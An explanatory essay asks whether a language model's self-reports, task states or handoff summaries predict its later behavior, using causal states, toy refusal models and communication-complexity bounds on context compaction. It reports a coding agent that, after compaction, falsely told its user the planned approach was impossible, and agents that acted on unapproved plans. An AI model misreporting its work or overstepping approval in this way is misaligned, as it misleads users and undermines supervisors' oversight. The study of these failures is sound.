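# Is a language model's stated current state a sufficient statistic for its future behavior?

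## What would it mean for a stated state to be sufficient?

A language model assistant often writes text describing its own current state or the state of its task. Examples include a statement that it is confident in its answer, a list of what a customer has asked for so far, and notes on a half-finished coding job for whoever takes over. Such a text is a stated state, and readers tend to treat it as a substitute for the conversation behind it. In statistics, a summary of data is a sufficient statistic if it predicts the quantity of interest as well as the full data do, an idea Ronald Fisher introduced around 1920. If someone tosses a coin a hundred times to estimate its bias, the number of heads is sufficient, because the order of the tosses adds no information about the bias.

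A coding assistant is working in two separate conversations. In one, it deleted a configuration file early on without asking, which annoyed the user. In the other, the user complained twice that it kept asking permission for trivial things. An hour later, both jobs have reached the same point, and the assistant's latest message in both conversations ends with "I'm ready to continue; nothing is blocked." Both users then send the same request, to clear out the old build files and finish the release notes. Can the next ten turns of one conversation differ from those of the other?

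The sentence is accurate both times, but the first assistant might list the files and wait for approval while the second deletes them immediately. We would need experiments to find out whether this happens and how often, but whether it is possible depends on how a language model produces text.

### What the model has to go on

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial for non-specialists, explains that the model uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Software called the decoder picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. In the tutorial's toy example, an assistant that handles refunds looks up the order with probability 0.637, escalates the case with probability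 0.202, asks a clarifying question with probability 0.142 and denies the request with probability 0.019. Choosing at random according to these probabilities is called sampling. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the likeliest options more likely, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. Halving the temperature in this example raises the probability of looking up the order to 0.869.

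Two runs from the same conversation can diverge completely because one token was sampled differently. A single pair of runs with different outcomes therefore shows nothing about the influence of the past. Showing that influence requires a difference in the probabilities of the outcomes.

The text a model reads at each step is its context, and the context window is the maximum length of that text. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Context windows*, describes a window of up to a million tokens that must hold the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), every message, any tool results, and the reply itself. Nothing else reaches the model from one turn to the next. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", so a developer who wants a conversation must resupply the earlier turns each time or use a service that does it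 automatically. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed throughout, so its output probabilities are a function of the context alone. The history is everything that has gone into the context so far, whether from the user, the assistant, tools or the system prompt.

On a real server this is only nearly true. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the leftover variation to server load. A busy server processes requests in larger batches. Batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, so rounding gives slightly different sums, even at temperature 0, where the decoder always picks the most likely token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this variation in token probabilities and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. It could therefore change which token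 is chosen when the top candidates are close. But the variation comes from other users' traffic and carries no information about the earlier conversation.

The outside world is a more serious channel, because whatever the tools return can carry information about the past. An agent that edited a file an hour ago will find it edited. Hydari and Iqbal accordingly count files, databases and stored memory as part of an agent's state, which makes it wider than the model's context. The continuation should therefore be defined as what the assistant does from this point on, given whatever the user and tools send next.

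The whole context is trivially sufficient. It determines a fixed model's output probabilities, no matter how the context came about, so nobody who has it can predict better by learning more about the past. The open question is whether the sentence or page at the end that states the model's current state is sufficient on its own.

### Screening off the past

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach supplied the useful term. A falling barometer often precedes a storm, but in the example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives, someone who already knows that the air pressure has dropped learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer. If the barometer is broken, the storm is just as likely. The pressure screens off the barometer from the storm. In the same way, a stated state is sufficient if it screens off the history from the continuation.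 In the notation of information theory:

I(future; history | statement) = 0

The left-hand side is a conditional mutual information. It is the number of bits by which the history improves a prediction of the future for someone who already has the statement. Since the statement is itself part of the history, the information that the history holds about the future splits neatly into what the statement already carries and what is left over:

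I(future; history) = I(future; statement) + I(future; history | statement)

Suppose the two pasts of the coding assistant are equally common, and that it asks before deleting with probability 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after the second. An observer who has only the closing sentence faces even odds, or one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the history reduces that to about 0.47 bits, so the sentence falls short by about 0.53 bits on this decision. If the assistant asked with probability 0.5 after both pasts, the shortfall would be zero. The sentence would then be sufficient, even though the decision would be as hard to predict as a coin flip. The opposite of sufficiency is hidden path dependence, in which histories that share the same stated state lead to different future behavior.

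The statistician Cosma Shalizi's notes, *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* (2016), give the general theory and explain why sufficiency matters. By a theorem of Blackwell and Girshick, someone with a sufficient statistic can follow the best possible strategy without the full data, whatever the decision and however they weigh mistakes. The notes also extend the idea to systems that take inputs, where the aim is to predict the system's response to each input, not which inputs will arrive. In a conversation, an annoyed user is more likely to send annoyed messages, but that depends on the user, so a fair comparison gives both assistants the same messages. The causal states group together all histories that lead to the same responses, and are the smallest sufficient summary.

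*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) applies similar reasoning to consecutive turns, with the current question in place of the statement. If only that question mattered, a model that had just hallucinated (made something up) would be no more likely to do so again than one that had not, and a table of the probabilities of moving between hallucinating and not hallucinating would have identical rows. The paper reports carryover from one turn to the next, so the past can help predict a model's behavior even when the current question is known.

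### Statements of different kinds

There are three kinds of stated state, and each is prone to a different kind of failure. A self-report describes the assistant's mood, confidence or intentions. It is disputed whether such reports rest on any real access to the model's own workings, but sufficiency requires only that they predict its future behavior.

A declared task state describes the job. The classic example is the belief state kept by booking systems, which might record that the customer wants a cheap restaurant in the north of town for four people. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) point out that general-purpose language models have no such record and act directly on the dialogue. They found that after a customer changes a value, the old value can still influence what the model does. A correct list of the customer's current wishes can therefore omit something that still affects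 the model's behavior.

A handoff summary is the longest of the three because it must let someone else, or the same model later, continue the work. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) reports that Pi, an open-source program for running coding agents, prompts the model to write one under set headings such as the goal, progress, key decisions and next steps. In practice the three types overlap. For example, "I'm ready to continue; nothing is blocked" combines a self-report with a description of the task state.

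### Prediction and replacement

The question has two readings, which call for different experiments. In the prediction reading, the history stays in the context, and the question is whether an observer who knows the statement would predict the assistant's behavior better by also knowing the history. In the replacement reading, the statement replaces the history in the context, and the question is whether the assistant still behaves the same.

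Agents routinely compact long conversations, replacing older parts with something shorter, usually a summary that the model writes, so that the rest will fit in the context window. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent then sends the model only the compacted text, even if the full transcript is still in storage. The model no longer receives any information missing from that text.

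A statement can be sufficient for an observer to predict what the assistant will do, yet insufficient for the assistant to continue without the history. Suppose an assistant and a user have worked on an email, and the assistant writes, "I'll send the draft above as soon as you confirm." The user confirms. In practically every conversation that ends this way, the assistant sends the email, so the history doesn't help an observer predict whether it will be sent. But if we delete the history and keep only the statement, the assistant no longer has the draft and has to ask for it or, worse, make one up. The statement predicted the assistant's behavior well because it referred to a draft that only the full context contained.

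If the assistant behaves exactly the same with the statement alone as it does after every history ending in that statement, then the statement is sufficient, because all those histories lead to the same behavior. But averages can hide a failure. Given only its closing sentence, the coding assistant might ask half the time before deleting, which is also the average over its two histories. A tester who compared only averages would conclude that removing the history changed nothing, even though it had greatly changed the assistant's behavior in each conversation.

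### Sufficient for what?

A short statement is unlikely to be sufficient for predicting behavior in every possible future. A user can always ask what the first message was, and two histories that differ only in that message will then lead to different answers. A claim of sufficiency therefore has to specify which futures it covers. In Tirmazi and colleagues' theory of compaction, the agent must settle on its summary before the next query arrives, and the length the summary needs depends on which queries might come.

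Whether a state is sufficient depends on what it is used to predict. *State-OPD* (2026) considers agents whose replies affect their environment only through the actions that software extracts from them. It proves that a shortened history that keeps the goal, observations and actions is sufficient for inferring the environment's hidden state. The probabilities of the model's own replies depend on the full history, but they cancel out of this calculation. The proof does not show that the shortened history is sufficient for predicting the model's next reply, because that prediction requires those probabilities.

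Whether a stated state is sufficient also depends on how far ahead we want to predict. A statement may suffice for the next turn and fail at the tenth, when the user brings up something that had not mattered until then. *Recursive memory for prediction and generation* (2026) describes a case where a memory is large enough to answer any question about how a random process will continue, with very little error, but too small to generate a continuation of that process step by step.

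Sufficiency is also different from truth. "Nothing is blocked" was true in both coding conversations, but it was not enough to predict what came next. Now suppose an assistant wrote "I'm tired" in exactly those conversations where it went on to give short answers, and nothing else in the history affected the length of its answers. The sentence would be sufficient for predicting length, whether or not a language model can be tired. Sufficiency is different from usefulness too. A note that the test suite takes forty minutes to run could be the most helpful line in a handoff, even though nearly all of the agent's behavior couldn't be predicted from it.

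Sufficiency on the replacement reading requires the same behavior, which people most easily confuse with good task performance. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the context grows, so an assistant may do better work from a summary than from the full history. It would then fail the test, because its behavior would have changed. Failures where the summary makes the work worse are more worrying. Woolford and Suzuki examined a coding agent that had settled on a way to do exactly what its user wanted, but whose context was compacted before it had built anything. Afterwards it delivered a workaround and told the user, wrongly, that the original approach was impossible. When they reran the session from that point with the history intact, the agent kept to its plan in 15 runs out of 15. None of the three compaction methods they tried matched that, and under the best of them the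 agent kept to its plan about twice as often as under either of the others.

Woolford and Suzuki collected complaints from users whose agents revived ideas the users had already rejected, or acted on plans still awaiting approval. Often no single important fact had gone missing. OpenAI's coding agent Codex displays a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. Developers have to decide what a summary must keep, but a summary that preserves every fact on their checklist may still change what the agent does.

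A tester who wants to know how an assistant behaves six hours into a job would like to describe the state of the job in a paragraph, paste it into a fresh conversation and test from there. This assumes that the replacement reading holds. A supervisor who reads only an agent's status messages is assuming that the prediction reading holds. If identical messages can precede different behavior, reading them more carefully will not help the supervisor predict which behavior will follow.

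## When do two conversations leave a model in the same state?

A statement that screens off the past has to preserve every difference between histories that would change what the assistant does later. The easiest way to find those differences is to start from the futures. Two histories leave a system in the same state if they give the same probability to everything that could follow:

h ~ h′ if P(future | h) = P(future | h′) for every possible future

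The symbol ~ stands for predictive equivalence. Two histories that are both equivalent to a third are also equivalent to each other, so the relation sorts all histories into separate groups, called causal states. An assistant that answered every question by tossing a fair coin would have a single causal state, because no history would change the odds of its next answer. An assistant that repeated seven different greetings in a fixed order would have seven causal states, one for each position in the order.

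Several people invented this construction independently. *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* traces it to the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who used it in the 1960s in a theory of explanation. The probabilist Frank Knight gave the most complete mathematical treatment in 1975. In 1989 the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young published the version used here and chose the word "causal", which Shalizi, Crutchfield's former student, considers loose. The states record which futures tend to follow which pasts, but no one can infer from that alone what would happen if they changed the past. Unlike most users of the theory, people who test language models can find out by editing a conversation and running it again.

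### A toy assistant

In an invented example, an assistant receives only borderline requests and either helps (H) or refuses (R). Its chance of refusing depends on its last two replies, written here with the older one first. It declares itself "cautious" after refusing and "open" after helping, but the declaration doesn't affect later replies.

| Last two replies | Long-run share | Chance of refusing next | Chance of refusing the request after next | Declaration |
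|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.13 | open |
| HR | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.56 | cautious |
| RH | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.22 | open |
| RR | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.72 | cautious |

The shares follow from the refusal chances, because in the long run the assistant enters each row as often as it leaves it. It moves from HR to RR 40% of the time and leaves RR 20% of the time, so RR is twice as common as HR. It moves from RH to HH 60% of the time and leaves HH 10% of the time, so HH is six times as common as RH. Every run of refusals starts with HR and ends with RH, so those two are equally common. HH, HR, RH and RR therefore occur in the ratio 6 : 1 : 1 : 2.

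For an event with probability p, the uncertainty in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). The assistant refuses 30% of the time overall, so an observer who knows nothing else has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether the next reply will be a refusal. An observer who knows the last two replies has 0.47, 0.97 or 0.72 bits, depending on the row, and 0.62 on average. Knowing the last two replies therefore reduces the uncertainty by about 0.26 bits on average.

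The declaration, though always true, leaves out more than a quarter of the information that the history gives about whether the model will refuse. "Cautious" follows RR twice as often as HR, so the chance of a refusal after it is (2 × 0.8 + 0.4) / 3, or 0.67. "Open" follows HH six times as often as RH, so the chance of a refusal after it is (6 × 0.1 + 0.4) / 7, or 0.14. An observer who has only the declaration is left with an average uncertainty of 0.69 bits, so the declaration supplies about 0.19 bits and leaves out about 0.07.

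Suppose the developer replaces the declaration with a count of refusals in the last two replies. A count of zero, one or two gives a refusal chance of 0.1, 0.4 or 0.8, the same as the full history gives, so the count loses no information about the next reply. But it treats HR and RH as the same, even though they give different chances of refusing the request after next. After HR, the assistant either helps, which makes its last two replies RH, or refuses, which makes them RR, so that chance is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56. After RH, the last two replies become HH or HR, and the chance is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.22.

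So the toy has four causal states, one for each row. It can't have more, because by construction the last two replies fix the probabilities of everything that follows.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, describe causal states as the end point of this kind of splitting. Histories that give the same probabilities for the next observation start in the same group. Groups are then split wherever the probabilities for the next two observations differ, then the next three, and so on, until all the histories in a group give the same probabilities for futures of every length. The toy example has three groups at the first step and four at every later step. The three groups are enough for an observer who only ever needs to predict the next reply. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics*, call such groups truncated causal states and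 note that they can be simpler than the full ones when the horizon is limited.

### What the theorems guarantee

Causal states are sufficient almost by definition. All the histories in a causal state give the same probabilities for the future, so knowing the state lets you predict the future as well as knowing the full history would. In the toy example, if you know that a conversation ended with HH, learning that it began with five refusals doesn't improve your prediction.

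Causal states also update recursively, which means that the current state and the next observation together determine the next state. To prove this, take two equivalent histories, u and v, and let the same reply a follow both. Because u and v are equivalent, they give the same probability to a, and the same probability to "a, and then F" for any later event F. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the probability of F once a has happened. This is therefore the same for both histories, so the extended histories ua and va are also equivalent. Someone who has kept only the causal state therefore never has to go back to the transcript. A later event can't make a forgotten detail matter again, because any detail that could matter later would already have put the two histories in different states.

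*Picking Up the Pieces* (Henter and Kleijn, 2013) explains that a summary is sufficient for the whole future if it predicts the next step perfectly and its next value always follows from its current value and the new observation. Showing that a summary has both properties replaces checking every possible future of a conversation, which nobody can do. Each label in the toy has only one of these properties. The declaration can be updated, since the next declaration depends only on the next reply, but it predicts poorly. The count predicts the next reply perfectly, but its current value and the next reply don't always determine its new value. If the count is one and the assistant then helps, the new count is one if the two replies before that were HR and zero if they were RH.

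Testing only the next reply can also rank summaries in the wrong order. The declaration leaves out 0.07 bits about the next reply and nothing more about the rest of the future, because an observer who remembers the declaration and sees the next reply knows the last two replies. The count leaves out only about 0.02 bits across the entire future. Yet the next-reply test would fail the declaration and pass the count as perfect.

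Causal states are also minimal. Shalizi and Crutchfield measure the size of a set of states by its entropy, the average number of bits needed to record which state the system is in, and prove that no set that predicts equally well has a lower entropy. The toy's four states take about 1.57 bits. The complete transcript would predict just as well but would need more space as the conversation grew.

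A small state can still depend on the distant past. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, use the example of the Even Process, which produces 0s and 1s at random except that the 1s always come in blocks of even length. The next symbol must be a 1 if the current block has an odd number of 1s so far; otherwise 0 and 1 are equally likely. If the last fifty symbols are all 1s, they don't reveal whether the block began fifty or fifty-one symbols ago, and a longer window has the same problem with longer blocks. Yet the word "odd" or "even" is enough to give the correct odds for the next symbol. A good statement of the current state may therefore contain information that no fixed number of recent turns provides.

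The last result is that the smallest sufficient set of states is unique, except for the names of the states and how it groups histories that have zero probability. *Identifiability of finite-state ε-machines from finite summaries* (2026) restates the consequence for systems with finitely many states, where two processes that produce the same observable probabilities have the same causal states and the same transitions between them. Two research teams that each learned everything about an assistant's behavior would therefore have to agree on its states, though they could disagree about whether to label one of them "cautious".

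Shalizi and Crutchfield prove these results for stationary processes, whose probabilities do not depend on when the observer starts watching. Conversations aren't stationary, since they have a first turn and the context fills up as they go. Knight's version of the theory doesn't require stationarity. A language model with fixed weights is also a fairly easy case, because the context includes how far the conversation has gone.

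### Why a statement must not merge states

We can also group histories by the wording of the statement they end in. The statement is sufficient only if all the histories in each group belong to the same causal state.

If the same statement can follow two histories in different causal states, then some future is more likely after one history than after the other. An observer who has only the statement must use a weighted average of the two probabilities, which always leaves more uncertainty than the separate predictions do on average. In the toy assistant, an observer who sees only "cautious" predicts a refusal with probability 0.67, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. An observer who could also tell HR from RR would face 0.81 bits on average. Shalizi and Crutchfield call the general result the Refinement Lemma, because it implies that any sufficient way of dividing up histories must match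 the causal states or divide them more finely.

A model's statements can divide histories more finely than causal states do without harming prediction. For example, an assistant might write "ready to continue" after some histories and "all set, carry on when you like" after others that belong to the same causal state. A tester needs to look for two conversations that end in the same statement and then go on differently. One such pair proves that the statement is insufficient, provided both histories can really occur. Matching pairs can't prove that it is sufficient, however many there are, because the tester may not have tried a continuation that would separate them.

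The replacement reading also fails when two conversations with different causal states produce the same statement. A context that holds only that statement has a single causal state, so it can match at most one of the two.

### User turns as inputs

In the toy, every request was of the same kind. When users can choose what to send, the definition becomes:

h ~ h′ if P(replies | h, user turns) = P(replies | h′, same user turns) for every possible sequence of user turns

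Inputs here include tool results as well as user messages. Barnett and Crutchfield worked out this theory for systems with inputs. They call the set of causal states, together with the probabilities of moving between them, an ε-transducer. The version without inputs is an ε-machine. Churilov (2026), in *Predictive Holonomy and Minimal Completion of Coarse Dynamics*, calls the relation itself "counterfactual predictive equivalence" and proves that the resulting states are still sufficient, recursive and minimal.

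A "counterfactual" user turn is one that a tester supplies, whether or not it would have followed in practice. In a log of real conversations, "Are you sure?" mostly appears after something has gone wrong, so it is evidence about the history. If a tester inserts it after every history, it no longer provides that evidence. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) makes the same distinction for robots and similar agents by treating actions as interventions rather than observations.

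Requiring agreement for every possible input can add states that would never show up in ordinary use. Suppose the toy assistant's users can also write "judge this by the standard you applied to my first request", and the assistant then refuses with a probability that depends on its first reply. Two conversations that both end in HH but began with different replies are now in different causal states. The number of states doubles from four to eight, even if no user ever sends that message.

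Whether to count such messages depends on what the states are for. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish models that cover all possible inputs from those that cover only the inputs that arise. In their example, an environment contains a hidden bit. One action resets the bit at random, another holds it in place, and after each action the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit. If the agent can hold the bit indefinitely, each new reading refines the estimate, and the environment has infinitely many causal states. When they connect the same environment to a controller that never holds the bit more than twice before a reset, five states are enough, plus one to mark actions that the controller never takes.

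For an assistant, the roles are reversed, and the inputs come from users. The smaller set of states is enough to forecast ordinary use, but the larger set is needed to account for users who deliberately look for unusual inputs.

Baltieri and colleagues also show that a state can be sufficient for predicting the environment without being sufficient for predicting the agent. For example, a handoff summary could describe a half-finished program well enough for a reader to predict the result of every test and command, but leave out what determines whether the assistant asks before deleting a file.

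### States as lists of predictions

A causal state is awkward to work with because it is a group of histories that may be very large. A predictive state representation, which Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh introduced, describes the same thing as a list of predictions. Each prediction concerns a test, and gives the probability of a particular sequence of outputs given a particular sequence of inputs. *Hilbert Space Embeddings of Predictive State Representations* (2013) gives the central idea, that someone who knows the expected outcome of every possible test knows the system's state completely.

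A few tests, called a core set, usually determine the results of all the others. For the toy assistant, two tests are enough. One gives the probability that it refuses the next request, and the other gives the probability that it refuses the next two. These probabilities are 0.1 and 0.04 after HH, 0.4 and 0.32 after HR, 0.4 and 0.16 after RH, and 0.8 and 0.64 after RR. Each pair is different, so the two numbers together identify the assistant's state, which determines the probability of any longer sequence.

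A fully sufficient self-description could consist only of predictions, such as "I would refuse the next request with probability 0.4, and the next two with probability 0.16." It would not need to mention mood, caution or what happened earlier, provided the predictions covered a core set, meaning a set whose probabilities determine those of all other future behavior. For a real assistant, nobody has identified a core set or knows whether one of manageable size exists.

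### Looking far enough ahead

Computer scientists studied a simpler form of this problem in the 1950s. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string of symbols and accepts or rejects it. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, the smallest automaton for a given set of strings has one state for each group of beginnings that allow the same continuations. Causal states extend this idea by grouping beginnings according to how probable each continuation is, not just whether it is allowed. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out this parallel.

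Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use the theorem to show how misleading it can be to compare states by their next step alone. They describe a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal as long as its column has space, so the state of the game is the number of disks in each column. Any two boards without a full column allow the same next moves. In one of their pairs of boards, the shortest sequence that is legal on one board but not the other has four moves. Yet about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves do not distinguish the boards.

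Suppose a Connect Four program ignores the board and picks one of the seven columns at random. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, its next move is legal in more than 99% of states, so it would look nearly perfect on a test of single moves even though it doesn't track the game at all. Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in neural networks trained on directions from New York taxi rides. The networks almost always chose a legal next turn, but the street map implied by their longer outputs looked little like Manhattan, and their navigation broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

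The toy assistant's HR and RH are an easy case because two replies are enough to tell them apart. In a long conversation, randomly chosen follow-up messages would rarely include the request that distinguishes two histories, just as random moves rarely fill a column.

Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-Based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, extend the Myhill-Nerode relation to language models. Two strings are equivalent if the model gives the same probabilities for the next symbol after both, whatever further text is added to each, including none. This comes close to the definition for conversations, because the further text can include anything a user might write. It is slightly too strict, though, because it also compares the probabilities the model assigns to the words of the user's next message, which a deployed assistant never writes. Two histories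 could lead to different predictions about the user but identical behavior by the assistant, and for present purposes they should count as the same state.

### Nearly the same state

The definition is of little use for a real assistant if it is applied exactly. Almost any change to the context slightly changes the probability of some future, so nearly every history would be its own causal state. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019) note in *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* that a process with a finite set of symbols and a memory of fixed length always has finitely many causal states, but that in the worst case each possible content of the memory is a separate state. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million tokens, the maximum number of states has about five million digits.

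When a simple process is observed imperfectly, the record can have infinitely many causal states. Henter and Kleijn start with a two-symbol process that repeats the last symbol with probability 2/3 and switches with probability 1/3. The next symbol depends only on the last one, so the process has two causal states. They then replace each symbol in the record with a random one 20% of the time. Half of the replacements match the original, so one recorded symbol in ten is wrong. They prove that this corrupted record has infinitely many causal states.

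This could easily happen in a study of an assistant. Suppose the two symbols are "helped" and "refused", and the program that records them mislabels one reply in ten. A single "refused" label leaves a 10% chance that the assistant actually helped. Each further "refused" label in a row makes it more likely that the latest reply was really a refusal, because refusals tend to follow refusals. If the record starts with a run of these labels, the probability that the next label is also "refused" is 0.6067 after one, 0.6172 after two and 0.6181 after three. It keeps rising toward a limit it never reaches, so every length of run gives a different prediction and belongs to a different causal state.

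The process still has only two states, but the observer no longer sees which one it is in. The best available summary is a probability for each hidden state, and probabilities can take infinitely many values. These summaries are called mixed states, and *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2020) credits the statistician David Blackwell with introducing them more than half a century ago. Even without labeling errors, the same problem arises whenever the output doesn't reveal which hidden state the process has moved to. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) discusses a process with three hidden states whose causal states, plotted by their probabilities, form a Sierpinski gasket, a triangle with triangular holes at every scale. Because such processes all have infinitely many causal states, *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) compares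 them by fractal dimension instead of by number of states.

The number of causal states depends on what the observer records as well as on the assistant. An observer who reads the full context has the model's entire input. If the observer records only "helped" or "refused", the rest of the text becomes a hidden state, and the observer may infer a more complicated process than the one that produced the text.

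But most of these infinitely many states hardly differ. In the example above, the predictions after three and after thirty "refused" labels agree to three decimal places. It makes sense to merge states that are close enough, and *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (2017) analyzes how much predictive power is lost when a finite number of merged states replaces an infinite set. Henter and Kleijn changed an existing method for reconstructing states from data so that it ignored small differences, and the modified method recovered the original two states from the corrupted record. Their proof that this works requires the effect of the noise to be less than a quarter of the smallest gap between the real states' predictions.

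Merging histories that are merely close is a problem because closeness, unlike exact equivalence, doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. Suppose a tester treats two histories as equivalent when their refusal probabilities differ by at most 0.15. A history with probability 0.4 matches one with 0.5, which matches one with 0.6, but 0.4 and 0.6 do not match. Carrasco and colleagues show that a tolerance therefore doesn't produce a unique set of states, and the result can depend on an arbitrary choice of which histories to group first. They prefer to divide the probabilities into fixed bands and treat two histories as equivalent if they always fall into the same bands. This gives a unique answer, but it separates 0.499 from 0.501 if a boundary lies between them.

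Small differences can also add up. If an assistant refuses each request with probability 0.001 after one history and 0.002 after another, a single reply would almost never be enough to tell the two apart. Over 1,000 requests, the chance of at least one refusal is 63% in one case and 86% in the other. A tolerance should therefore apply to the whole stretch of conversation that matters. Conditional mutual information can measure the difference over that stretch if the formula defines the future as all of it. It also avoids the grouping problem, because it can be computed without deciding which histories count as the same.

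But the shortfall is an average, so it gives little weight to rare histories. Suppose that after 999 out of 1,000 conversations ending in the same statement, the assistant asks before deleting anything, and after the remaining one it deletes without asking. The statement's shortfall on that decision is about 0.01 bits, far less than the toy declaration's 0.07. To find the exception, a tester has to compare individual histories.

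## How long must a statement be to replace the history?

A statement lets its reader answer all later questions without error only if histories that call for different answers get different statements. If later questions can separate the possible histories into N classes, the statement must therefore have at least N possible forms. A text of b bits can take 2^b forms, so the statement needs at least log₂ N bits to replace the history.

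*Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that has been investigating a time-zone bug. The agent now only has to name the file to edit and decide whether its function should return dates with or without a time zone. The six histories in the example lead to only four different pairs of answers, so the agent needs to keep only log₂ 4 = 2 bits from its past.

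Suppose instead that a user has gone through 100 files with an assistant and marked each one to keep or delete. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes. A 99-bit summary can take only half that many forms, so at least two outcomes must share a summary, and they differ on at least one file. If the user later asks about that file, the assistant reads the same summary in both cases, so it can't answer correctly in both. *KVMEM* (Chai, Wang et al., 2026) makes the same argument about any summary that loses information.

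The required length depends on what the user will ask as much as on the history. Seven bits are enough if the user will only ask how many files to delete, and one bit is enough if the user will only ask whether that number is odd or even. Mehrotra and colleagues tested a harder case by giving agents 16 labeled values and then asking for them in arbitrary order. Accuracy was 99.7% when all 16 values were available and 9.2% when only two were. Missing information caused the errors, since the agents still answered almost perfectly about the values they had.

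Someone who knew which file the user would ask about could also manage with one bit. With 100 files, a summary written before the question arrives needs 99 more bits than one written afterwards. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) gives this difference as the question's entropy, the average number of bits needed to say which question it is. That is too low here, because naming one of 100 files takes only about 6.6 bits.

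Agents could avoid this problem by keeping the full transcript and writing a new summary for each question, but that would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that each 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes with Claude Fable 5.

### Compaction as a one-way message

Tirmazi and colleagues' *Context Compaction Theory* turns this into a general result by describing compaction as two games. In the selection game, the player keeps items from the history, such as messages or tool results, up to a size budget. A question then arrives, and the answer must come from the kept items. In the generation game, the player may write any message that fits the budget, including words that appear nowhere in the history. LangChain's message-trimming tool selects items, Codex generates a message, and Claude Code does both.

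The generation game matches a problem that computer scientists have studied for decades. Alice has one piece of data and Bob has another. Alice sends Bob a single message without seeing his data, and Bob must compute something that depends on both. The problem's one-way communication complexity is the smallest message length that lets Bob always compute the correct answer, or that keeps the error below a chosen level. In compaction, Alice's data is the history, her message is the summary, and Bob's data is the later question.

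Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the smallest summary budget that achieves a given error equals the one-way communication complexity at that error. A compaction method has one rule for turning a history into a summary and another for answering a question from that summary. Alice needs the first rule to write her message, and Bob needs the second to answer from it. Every compaction method is therefore a communication protocol with the same message length and the same errors, and vice versa. If the rules involve chance, the same argument works for each outcome of the random choices, and averaging over those outcomes completes the proof.

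The proof is little more than a change of names, so known results about communication apply directly to summaries. One is about checking whether two sets share a member. Tim Roughgarden's lecture notes, *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), show that if both sets come from the same n possible members, Alice must send n bits to guarantee that Bob answers correctly. Even if Bob may be wrong a third of the time, the length of Alice's message must still grow in proportion to n.

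A coding agent could easily face this problem. Suppose it has recorded which outside packages a project uses, and the user later pastes a list of packages with known security flaws and asks whether the project uses any of them. The list could consist of any one package, so a summary that always lets the agent answer correctly must determine exactly which packages the project uses.

A generated summary can be much shorter than one made by selecting items from the history. Suppose there are 1,024 possible items, each taking 10 bits to write down, and any combination of them may have come up. A generated summary can record which ones did using one bit per possible item, or 1,024 bits in all. A selected summary can contain only items that came up. To avoid errors, it must be a different subset for each of the 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations, and there are only 2¹⁰²⁴ subsets, so one of the summaries must be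 the full set. That summary is possible only when all the items came up, and it takes 10,240 bits.

A lower bound of this kind holds for any reader, however capable, but an upper bound shows only that some method exists, and a language model may be unable to carry it out. The theorem covers a single compaction, and further compactions can only lose more information. It also assumes that the questioner hasn't seen the summary, but a user who reads it first can ask about whatever it left out.

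### Fifteen thousand web addresses

Set membership, the task of answering whether a given item was on a list, is a good test because the shortest possible summary length is known. A Bloom filter comes close to that length. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. For each item on the list, several fixed formulas called hash functions pick positions in the row, and the bits there are set to 1. To check an item later, the program uses the same formulas to find its positions and reads those bits. If any bit is 0, the item was definitely not on the list. If all are 1, it probably was, though other items may have set those bits.

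A Bloom filter needs about 1.44 × N × log₂(1/ε) bits to store N items with a false positive rate of ε. For 15,000 items and a 1% false positive rate, that is about 144,000 bits, or 18 kB. Any method that never misses a listed item needs at least about 100,000 bits at that rate.

Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 web addresses into the context of Claude Opus 4.8 and ran Anthropic's compaction service on it. They told the service that the summary would be used only to answer questions about whether an address was on the list. They then asked 200 such questions, half about addresses on the list and half about other addresses from the same dataset, each in a fresh request that contained only the summary. They did this three times, with different lists.

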